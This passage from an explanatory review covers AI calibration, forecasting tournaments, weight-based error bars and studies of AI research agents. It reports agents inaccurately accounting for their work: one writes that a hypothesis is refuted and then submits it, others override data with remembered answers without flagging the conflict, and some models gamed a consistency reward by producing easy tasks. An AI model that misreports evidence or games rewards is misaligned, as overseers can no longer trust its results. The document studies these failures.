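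OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training could make a model's calibration worse. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the calibration error rose from 0.007 (less than one percentage point) in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training. The error was measured on the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, not on any confidence it stated to a user.

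Rewarding right answers can have this effect even if the model loses no information. Suppose a model gives answer B a probability of 70% and answer C 30%, and both figures are accurate. If it picks answers at those rates, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always picks B, it is right 70% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of B towards 100%, and the probability no longer indicates how likely B is to be right.

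The model may still be able to report its doubt when asked. Also in 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues asked models trained this way to state their confidence. The stated figures were usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often with about half the error. Dietterich was right that training on human ratings can damage calibration, but the damage depends on whether one measures the model's probabilities or its stated confidence.

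### Signals inside the network

Researchers can also look for signs of uncertainty in a model's internal activity. In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma models with a tool that splits this activity into simpler components. Some components were active when the model read the name of a film, city, song or sports player it could state facts about, and others were active when the name was unfamiliar. When the researchers strengthened the components for unfamiliar names, the model declined to answer questions about famous ones. When they strengthened the components for familiar names, it invented facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

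Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declined by default to answer questions about people, but recognising a name suppressed this default. The researchers gave it an invented name, Michael Batkin, and it declined to say what sport he played. When they activated the components that normally respond to familiar names, it said he played chess.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the same model gave a famous paper that he didn't write. Anthropic's explanation is that the familiar name had switched off the model's default of declining to answer, although it couldn't recall any of his papers. This could easily happen in science. A model that has read thousands of papers about a cancer gene will recognise the gene's name, and may then answer a question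 about its role in a rare tissue that none of those papers examined.

A more general signal would predict error on any question. In 2025 Iván Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the activity of models with 7 to 70 billion weights after they read a question but before they wrote anything. A simple probe trained on trivia questions could predict from this activity whether the answer would be right. It also worked on other kinds of factual question, and it predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. It did poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning, perhaps because a model that hasn't started a calculation doesn't yet have the information to predict whether it will go wrong.

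### Reporting doubt and acting on it

A model that carries a useful signal may still report it badly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested how well models, including GPT-5-mini and three smaller or comparable ones, describe the reasons for their own choices. In one task, a model chose between two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would take them, and named the property that had mattered most. The researchers used thousands of a model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave each property. These weights predicted about 80% of its choices in new cases, but the model named the property that was decisive according to the weights only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimated weights. Still, the models' choices were more consistent than their explanations of them.

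Knowing more facts doesn't make a model better at abstaining either. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on which each wrong answer cancels out a right one. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13 on a scale from −100 to 100. It answered more questions correctly than any other model, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of abstaining. Most of the other models scored below zero, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for wrong answers in the question, models abstained more, but still not enough.

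Abstaining is also only one way to deal with doubt. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue that a model should work out what would reduce its uncertainty. They measure this by

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after finding out

where uncertainty is the entropy, −Σ p log p, of the possible answers. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit.

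Suppose someone asks how dense mercury is, and a model is evenly split between 13.5 grams per cubic centimetre, the density of the metal, and 5.4, the density of the planet. Asking which one the person means would gain one bit of information, enough to settle the answer. If the model is instead evenly split between two figures for a compound because it has never read the measurement, asking the person what they mean would gain nothing, but looking up the measurement would gain one bit. The model is 50% confident in both cases, so it couldn't decide from its confidence alone whether to ask the person or look up the measurement.

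### Predicting success before trying

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve, but more capable models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude family showed a trend towards more accurate estimates, and most Claude models were worse than several of the Llama and GPT models at telling which tasks they could solve.

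In another experiment, researchers presented the tasks as work contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, with its earlier attempts and their outcomes still in its context. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. On average, a model that accepted every contract would therefore break even, and one that accepted only the tasks it could do would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

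Poor calibration can cancel the benefit of good discrimination here. A model that estimates a 90% chance of success on every task it can do and a 70% chance on every task it can't has perfect discrimination. But both estimates are above 50%, the point at which a contract is worth accepting, so the model accepts every contract and earns nothing. If it lowered every estimate by 30 points, it would accept only the tasks it could do and earn the full 50 cents.

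Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in a similar way. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although it was no better at telling which tasks it would succeed at. Its stated confidence fell only a little, so it had also become reluctant to take risks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made almost no money. Every model kept predicting that it would succeed at more than half of the tasks, even when it could see that it had often failed. The models made reasonable decisions given their estimates, so the problem was that the estimates were inaccurate.

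Models were no better at judging their chances on long tasks. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software problems that required many steps, and asked them after every step how likely they were to succeed. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling the problems they would solve from the ones they would fail after submitting an answer than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on problems they would fail, so their discrimination between the two improved at first and then got worse. Several of them judged much better when the researchers asked them to review the submitted answer, a step that a scaffold could routinely include. Models trained to reason did no better than the others.

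This matters for an agent that has to decide whether to continue an experiment, and agents that fail to recognise an uninformative result may have a related problem. But the newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are about a year old. Barkan and colleagues had to turn off the models' reasoning in the two experiments with short tasks, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before estimating its chances of success. They had no human results for comparison, but they cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models predicted their own performance on trivia and on interpreting drawings about as well as people did, or better. The code is public, so other researchers could repeat the long tasks with current models.

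### A good record at forecasting

Forecasting contests provide the best evidence against the critics. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The entrants are bots, each made of language models and software that searches the news and combines estimates. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus then compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer.

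Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals:

| Season | Bots' score (0 is a tie) |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave it 61% and the bots 50%, the bots would score about −20. The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Individually, the professionals kept more of a lead, with four of the ten beating every bot.

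In September 2026 AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings from 20 August, when bots held three of the top five places. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such bots.

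These results are evidence of good calibration because the scoring heavily penalizes overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 95% will score 32 points lower on average than one who says 70%. A team that was regularly this overconfident could not stay within a point of the professionals unless it knew far more about the events or the professionals were just as overconfident.

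However, this calibration reflects the whole bot, not just its language model. The winner in spring 2026, GreeneiBot2, ran several searches in parallel and combined the forecasts from multiple runs. Metaculus's own bots use a standard prompt that tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. Software can also correct overconfidence without changing the model's own estimates. If a model's 90% forecasts have come true only 75% of the time, a program can replace 90% with 75% from then on.

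A plain model with a news service does less well. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's own bot, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

Forecasting events and predicting one's own success may be separate skills. A bot built on GPT-5.1 did best of the 65 bots that Metaculus ran with its standard prompt in spring 2026, but Barkan and colleagues found GPT-5.1 overconfident about its own success at programming. The comparison is rough because the bot used more reasoning and had access to news. A cleaner test would have the same bots also forecast their own results on future tasks, and would score both kinds of forecast the same way.

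### Borrowed calibration and questions without answers

An AI system could also be well calibrated because it copies someone who is. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, a system by the company Cassi AI ranked above them for the first time.

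In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects that the institute collected its human forecasts in 2024, mostly from individuals working alone. The institute warns that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also points out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Copying a price is often sensible, but it requires no knowledge of one's own uncertainty, and it wouldn't help with a new scientific hypothesis, which has no market price.

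The bots in Metaculus's tournaments couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, so that result is harder to explain by copying. But all contests can score only questions that somebody will resolve. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes some that are harder to score. A conditional question might ask what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy, and nobody can resolve it if the government doesn't. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but were still worse than the best people.

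Causal questions are harder still, and most questions about what an experiment will show are causal. If a party tends to win elections during recessions, its victory will predict a weak economy even if its policies are good. Researchers at the institute are testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which a player can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This makes it possible to answer causal questions, at least within the game.

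In an earlier post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander tried a question whose answer nobody can check until 2040. One company's AI gave a probability of 7%, another's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could have relied on the same articles and made the same mistake.

A good average can also hide poor calibration in one field. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to 100 claims about elections, of which 85 come true, and 70% to 100 claims about new technology, of which 55 come true. Overall, 140 of the 200 claims come true, which is exactly 70%, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. Forecasters may do badly on AI in particular. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end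 of the year. One surprise like this proves little, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. But he says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train calibration directly if they have an answer key. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT had a model give an answer along with its confidence q, and rewarded it with

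reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, it gets 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, an average of 0.36. If it states 100%, it gets 1 or −1, an average of only 0.2. Whatever the chance of being right, the best policy is to state it accurately.

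The first term is necessary because the Brier score alone would reward a model for giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. With both terms, an answer that has probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states its confidence as p, so an answer more likely to be right always earns more.

Damani and colleagues trained a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights on questions that require combining several facts. Ordinary training for right answers left a calibration error of 0.37. With the added Brier term, the error was 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). On kinds of question the model had not trained on, the error was still about half that of ordinary training. This remaining error is large, and it matters because research questions will often be unlike the training questions.

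*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tries to train a model to judge which tasks it can do, without using an answer key. The model generates tasks that it classes as within or beyond its abilities, then judges each one eight times. Its reward is the share of judgements that match the majority. After 30 rounds, a Llama model's judgements matched its own earlier ones 43.0% of the time, up from 33.6% (the "28%" gain reported in the paper is relative). Its score on an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. Progress had mostly stopped by the end of the 30 rounds.

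The weakness is that the reward measures consistency. If all eight of a model's answers are that it can do an impossible task, it gets full marks, while a five-to-three split on a borderline task gets 0.625. Kale and Dhami also had to filter out tasks that were too simple or too complex, because the models had begun to get easy agreement by producing them.

### Error bars from the weights

Another approach is to look for uncertainty in the weights themselves. Highfield traces it to work on CovidSim, the Imperial College London simulation that influenced Britain's first lockdown. Peter Coveney, Wouter Edeling and colleagues counted 940 inputs to the program, chose 60 that looked important, and ran the simulation thousands of times with different plausible values. Nineteen inputs dominated the predictions, and three of them explained between half and two-thirds of the spread in predicted deaths,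 depending on the scenario. A neural network has far more weights than CovidSim has inputs, and no individual weight represents a quantity like an incubation period, so experts can't choose the important ones by hand.

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, find them mathematically. Training ends with one set of weights, but slightly different sets might have fitted the data almost as well. If those sets give similar predictions, the data have settled the answer, and if they disagree, it is uncertain. The method has four steps:

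1. Find the few directions in which changing the weights would affect the fit to the data most. A direction is a combination of changes to many weights at once.
2. Calculate how far the weights could plausibly move in each direction.
3. Draw random sets of weights within those limits, run the network with each, and use the spread of the outputs as an error bar.
4. Add directions until the 90% error bars contain at least 90% of a set of held-out measurements.

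The second step uses the formula

variance = 1 / (β × λ + 1/s²)

where λ measures how sharply the fit worsens in that direction, s² is the variance allowed before seeing the data, and β sets how much the data count. In standard Bayesian statistics β grows with the number of data points. With 1,000 points, and with λ, s² and the measurement noise all set to 1, the variance is 1/1,001. The weights can hardly move in the most important directions, so the method has to add many less important ones, and these can distort the predictions. Edeling and Coveney instead use the average error per data point. In this example the variance is then 1/2, however many points there are.

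They tried this on three networks. One with 2,701 weights learned a wavy curve from 50 noisy points. It needed two directions to give good error bars, while the standard approach needed 31. Another, with about a million weights, predicted the strength of concrete. It needed three directions, while the standard approach's error bars covered only about 60% of the measurements even with 50 directions. But the researchers checked the error bars for concrete against the same held-out measurements they had used to choose the number of directions. New measurements would be a better test, ideally from mixtures unlike any in the training data.

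The third network, with about 1.6 million weights, is the closest to a chatbot. It writes the formulas of molecules one symbol at a time. With its normal weights, 8,692 of 10,000 formulas were valid. When Edeling and Coveney varied the weights in one, two and three directions, the number of valid formulas fell to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435 respectively. They were studying how sensitive the network was, and had not expected to improve its calibration, which was already reasonable. The experiment shows that the method can run on a small language model of molecules, but not that the method can distinguish good formulas from bad ones.

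Leading language models are much larger, and Highfield notes that nobody has shown the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations. Size may not be the main obstacle, though. *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a related method that works on models with up to 500 million weights. Other researchers have applied a similar idea to only the small set of weights that developers add when they fine-tune a language model, and Edeling and Coveney suggest extending their method in the same way.

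Uncertainty about the weights would still not account for errors caused by an ambiguous question, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out, or by a mistake that all the training data share. If every handbook in the training data gives the same misprinted melting point, any set of weights that fits the handbooks well will reproduce the misprint with a very small error bar.

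## Do AI research agents follow the evidence?

If an agent suspects that every handbook misprints a substance's melting point, it can measure the melting point itself. The measurement helps only if the agent believes it, or at least works out why it disagrees with the handbooks. In mathematics, a proof checker would catch this kind of mistake, but most sciences have no such check. Three studies from 2026 examined whether research agents use the evidence they collect, whether their answers depend on it, and where their reasoning goes wrong when they misuse it.

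### Results that agents collect and don't use

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In others the agent had to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution, the structure of an unknown molecule, or the wiring of a closed circuit. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, with each model run in two simple scaffolds.

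The best agents scored nearly full marks on some of the guided procedures, but no combination of model and scaffold reached 60% on the hardest ion and molecule tasks.

To study how the agents reached their answers, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label just over 600 of the runs. It marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgement, and drew links between them. Evidence counted as ignored if no link led from it to a later judgement or hypothesis.

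| What happened in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored at least one result | 68% |
| It stated at least one hypothesis that it never tested | 53% |
| It revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It checked one hypothesis with several independent tests | 7% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position. It guessed an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogens where the real spectrum had one from three, and the agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, explaining that simulations can have errors. A simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure, so simulation error was a poor explanation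 for the mismatch.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% figure counts runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. The share of individual results ignored could be much lower. An agent that used each result 95% of the time would have a 23% chance of ignoring at least one in a run with five results, and a 64% chance in a run with 20. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its runs, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 35%.

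The 26% is also a share of all runs, including those in which the agent had no reason to revise its hypothesis because nothing contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of its runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. That record is more mixed than one would expect from the overall figure.

The labels are another source of doubt. Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of them. But evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing, and the labelling model's instructions were to omit uncertain links. Reviewers checking the links on a diagram can easily overlook a missing one. The paper's appendix also gives two conflicting sets of figures. Its table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 revising after contrary evidence in 41% of runs, but the text a few pages earlier gives 4%. The individual examples are convincing, but these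 problems make the exact rates uncertain.

### Is the model or the scaffold to blame?

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested each model on questions about the facts and reasoning that the tasks required, then used the scores to predict which runs would succeed. Of the variation in success that their analysis explained, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the failures, and that developers will have to train models to reason scientifically.

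The comparison can't support a conclusion that broad. Both scaffolds ran the same basic loop and differed mainly in whether the agent wrote its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text or used a structured format for the calls, so similar results were to be expected. The researchers acknowledge that they left out planners, summaries of earlier work and teams of specialised agents. The 1.5% therefore shows only that one small change to the scaffold hardly mattered.

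Their other experiment is better evidence. They started agents partway through a task, with the opening steps of an earlier run already in the context. When the task was to build a machine-learning model, just one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. When the task was to identify ions or molecules, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run, and nearly complete failed runs cut the success rate to 12% or less. An agent that inherits a wrong line of reasoning therefore tends to continue it, which is a reason to have a fresh agent review the raw results without the first agent's notes.

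A scaffold can at least make an agent record changes in its beliefs. In the runs described in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, but never wrote down a belief and updated it. When a protocol required it to state how probable each hypothesis was, every change in belief came with the evidence for it. Such a record makes an agent's work easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the final answer depends on the evidence. The agent with the isopropyl ester, for example, wrote down the refutation and ignored it.

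Any of the critics' three limits could lead an agent to ignore evidence. The agent might be unable to work out what a result implies, trust something else more, or already be too sure of its answer. The labels don't distinguish these reasons. They also don't show whether ignoring the evidence changed the answer, since an agent that already knows the answer can skip half the data and still be right.

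### Why one run can't show where an answer came from

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents' answers depend on the data they receive. Many benchmarks give an agent a dataset and a question, then mark its answer against a key. People usually assume that a right answer came from the data.

One of their questions asks which of four genes researchers used as a marker for endothelial cells (which line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, and the data file shows that these cells express PECAM1 far more than other cells do. One student might calculate the expression of all four genes and report the highest. Another might know from a textbook that PECAM1 is the standard marker and run the same calculation, but would answer PECAM1 whatever the result. Their code, output and answers would be identical, so an examiner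 who saw only this run couldn't tell the two students apart.

The examiner can tell the two students apart by swapping the values for PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, in the file. The first student will then answer PAX7, while the second will still answer PECAM1. Zhang and Li prove more generally that, for any run on the original data, two agents could behave identically in that run but respond differently to altered data.

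They therefore made several versions of each data file:

- In one, they shuffled the cells and genes and changed identifying labels, which left the evidence intact.
- In another, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting PECAM1.
- In a third, they reversed it, for example by swapping PECAM1 and PAX7.

They confirmed each edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance. They also rewrote every file in the same format, because during development one agent had spotted a swap from a file name hidden in the compressed data.

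A run counts towards evidence-grounded accuracy if the agent passes three tests. It must answer correctly on the original file. When the evidence is missing, it must change its answer or report that the data don't support an answer. When the evidence is reversed, it must give the answer the reversed evidence supports. On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs were right on the original file, but only three passed all the tests.

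### Right answers without the data

Zhang and Li used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of individual cells. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Right with data | Right without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
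| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the Claude agents got 95% right with the data and 83% right without it, so the data added only 12 percentage points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. These figures come from only 18 questions, and the margins of error are wide. For example, the share of runs in which Opus 5.5 followed reversed data could plausibly be from 39% to 80%. But harmless edits changed the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did, so chance doesn't explain the low scores.

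The agents often noticed that something was wrong. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, Opus 5.5 reported that the gene wasn't in the dataset but chose it anyway as "the only option left". This was sensible for a multiple-choice question, because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types. Across all the questions with missing evidence, the Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but they still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs.

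Much of this failure comes from the format of the test. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with missing evidence and never on the original data. The option is only a partial fix, because the agents still didn't abstain in the other 43% of runs with missing evidence. The failure belongs with the third limit, models' knowledge of their own uncertainty, since the agents should have abstained. It also supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that models learn to guess from tests.

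Reversed evidence is a harder test, because the data then support a definite answer. The Claude agents gave the answer that the reversed data supported in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. To find out why, Zhang and Li took ten questions that named genes and replaced the names with meaningless codes in both the questions and the data. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, about chance level. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, so they could do the analysis. With the names replaced, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

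So the agents could read the data correctly, but what they had learned in training often overrode the data. Science News describes a simpler case, in which a YouTuber asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a pen at both ends and let go of one. ChatGPT predicted that the loose end would drop. When he then held the pen level with one hand on live video, ChatGPT replied that it had rotated "exactly as expected".

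Hiding names would be an easy safeguard to add in real research. Many scientists already analyse data blind, without knowing which patients got the drug, because expectations can influence their analysis. A scaffold could give an agent coded gene names, have it commit to a result, and then restore the names so the agent could compare the result with the literature.

### When it is reasonable to doubt the data

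A scientist shouldn't always trust a data file. One question was which cells in the retina express RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in rod cells. Zhang and Li moved the gene's values from the rods to the cones, the retina's other main light-sensing cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found that RHO was highest in the cones, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods. Zhang and Li count this as a failure, but Sonnet was right that rods express RHO and that the file was wrong.

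The odds formula shows when such doubts are justified. Suppose that one in 10,000 well-established facts of this kind is wrong, and that one file in 1,000 has its labels swapped. A file that contradicts the fact is then about 1,000 times as likely if the fact is wrong as if it is right, which raises the odds that the fact is wrong from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10. The file is strong evidence against the fact, but its labels have still probably been swapped.

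The wording of some questions also makes the original answer defensible. For example, the PECAM1 question asks which marker researchers used, and editing the file afterwards doesn't change what they did. Evidence-grounded accuracy therefore measures whether an agent's answer follows its data, which is not always the same as reasoning well.

Two other results suggest that good judgement explains only some of the failures. In most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, whereas a scientist who rejects a measurement should report it and give a reason. Even when the reversed evidence was just a shift in the proportions of different cells, the agents followed it in only 67% of runs. Such a shift would not surprise a biologist, because these proportions vary from one sample to another. This behaviour is closest to the second limit, because the agents had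 to weigh one source, the file, against what they remembered from many others, and they often favoured their memory without comparing the two.

The agents' reports of how well the data supported their answers were more informative than the answers. After a reversal, agents reported that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of the runs where they followed the data, compared with 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer. A scaffold could flag any answer that the agent rates as poorly supported.

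Benchmarks would not reward agents for following the evidence. Zhang and Li had Claude Opus 5.5 use the original answer key to grade runs on files whose data had been reversed. When it compared a run that followed the reversed data with one that didn't, it gave the first a higher mark only about 12% of the time. This rose to 83% when the researchers told it that matching the key was not enough. Developers who train agents against an ordinary answer key may therefore be rewarding them for remembering the literature.

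In four synthetic genetics problems, the agents could recall little that would help them. Their answers changed with the data about as consistently as possible, given how much they varied between runs on the same data. But even Opus 5.5 solved these problems only 42% of the time. The agents were limited here by how well they could analyse the data.

### Repairing a system without finding the fault

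Zhang and Li gave their agents the data, but a scientist also has to choose experiments and work out what the results imply about a hidden cause. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both tasks, using artificial systems with invented names so that the agents could not answer from memory. The researchers, who work at the drug company Relation Therapeutics, describe the test environment separately in *LUCA* (2026).

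Each system has 20 genes that turn each other up and down, three external signals, and three measurable traits, such as an "adaptation score". Each system also has one fault, which is a gene stuck high, a gene stuck low, or a signal that is always on. The agent can see the traits but not the network. It can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can raise, lower or block genes and turn on signals. It must then name the fault before it can try to repair the system.

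Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 systems of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also repaired all 20 and correctly diagnosed 35%. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3 each repaired 90% and correctly diagnosed 20%. All seven models that Gogleva and colleagues tested were better at repairing than at diagnosing. With only 20 systems, however, the margins of error are large (plus or minus 24 percentage points for Opus 4.6's diagnoses).

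This kind of gap between repair and diagnosis is easy to produce. Opening a window can cool an overheated house without fixing its stuck thermostat. Similarly, changing a gene further down the chain in the artificial systems can cancel out the fault without correcting it. Only one of the 43 possible faults is the correct diagnosis, but several different changes may restore the traits. A simple program that blocked each gene once and added up the effects repaired 70% of the systems and correctly diagnosed 10%.

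The gap matters in medicine because a treatment that only compensates for a fault may stop working if something else changes. It also limits what a successful experiment can show about an AI scientist. If an agent proposes a drug that works on cells in a dish, the result confirms the drug's effect but not the agent's explanation of it.

### Where the diagnosis goes wrong

Gogleva and colleagues knew every network exactly, so they could calculate the result of any experiment under any possible fault. They used these calculations and data from 420 sessions with 60 systems to rule out several explanations for the wrong diagnoses.

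The agents weren't good at choosing informative experiments. About 24% of their choices could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, only slightly more than the 19% expected from random choices. The permitted experiments could have identified the fault in 53 of the 60 systems. The failures weren't simply due to too few experiments either, since sessions with more experiments than usual for that model led to a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

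Even so, in systems where the experiments could rule out a rival explanation, agents saw at least one result that did so in 91% of sessions, usually with many experiments still to come. They diagnosed only 30% of those systems correctly. One such result isn't always enough. Of the 39 systems whose rivals could all be ruled out, 15 needed more than one experiment to do it. But the agents' accuracy was about the same, at 31%, in systems where no rival fitted the initial symptoms.

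Gogleva and colleagues then took records of 43 real investigations, nearly all of them by Opus 4.6, and asked all seven models about them. They varied how much help the models received:

| What the model was given | Correct answers (range across models) | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment, two possible faults, and the result each fault predicts | 97–100% | 50% |
| The whole record, two possible faults, and the results each fault predicts | 88–100% | 50% |
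| The whole record and two possible faults | 51–74% | 50% |
| The whole record only | 37–77% | about 2% |

The models could therefore find the decisive experiment in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it when they were told what results to expect from each fault. They did much worse when they had to predict those results themselves, and the worst did no better than a coin toss. All seven models showed this drop, which also appeared when the records came from Qwen 3.5's investigations.

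This is the clearest link between an agent's failure and the first limit. To compare two faults, the model has to work out what would happen if it blocked gene 5 while gene 12 was stuck high, and what would happen if a signal was stuck on instead. That requires a world model that can predict the results of interventions. Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted 92% of the traits when asked about new combinations of changes. But it could base those predictions on experiments in the system it was studying, whereas it had no experiments from a system with the rival fault, because that system doesn't exist.

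One result doesn't fit this explanation. Qwen 3.5 named the right fault in 77% of the records when it had no candidates to choose from, but picked the right one of two candidates only 53% of the time, though that should be easier. Perhaps, when given two candidates, Qwen compared them superficially instead of working through the record. Some of the difference could also be chance, since there were only 43 records.

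The models also had to answer these questions in a single reply of at most 1,024 tokens, without running any code. Few biologists could simulate a network of 20 genes in their heads either. A biologist would write a program, and an agent with a scaffold can do the same. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes a system in which an agent states its theory as a causal model that a computer can run, so each theory makes definite predictions that an experiment can refute. This should help with the step on which Gogleva and colleagues' models did worst. But the predictions in their test came from the true network, which no scientist has. An agent would have to build its own model from its experiments, and could get that wrong too.

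The agents that diagnosed correctly had usually tested the faulty part in both directions, for example by raising a gene and also lowering it. They were right in 71% of the sessions in which they did this, compared with 4% when they tested it in only one direction. Instructing agents to test every gene they suspect in both directions would be easy but might not help, because an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly.

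### Results that prove nothing

Gogleva and colleagues also showed the models results that couldn't distinguish between the two faults. Suppose one fault should produce a reading of 0.50 and the other 0.52, readings often vary by 0.05, and the experiment gives 0.53. The models correctly answered that such results were inconclusive only 30% to 53% of the time, and otherwise usually chose the fault whose predicted reading was slightly closer to the result.

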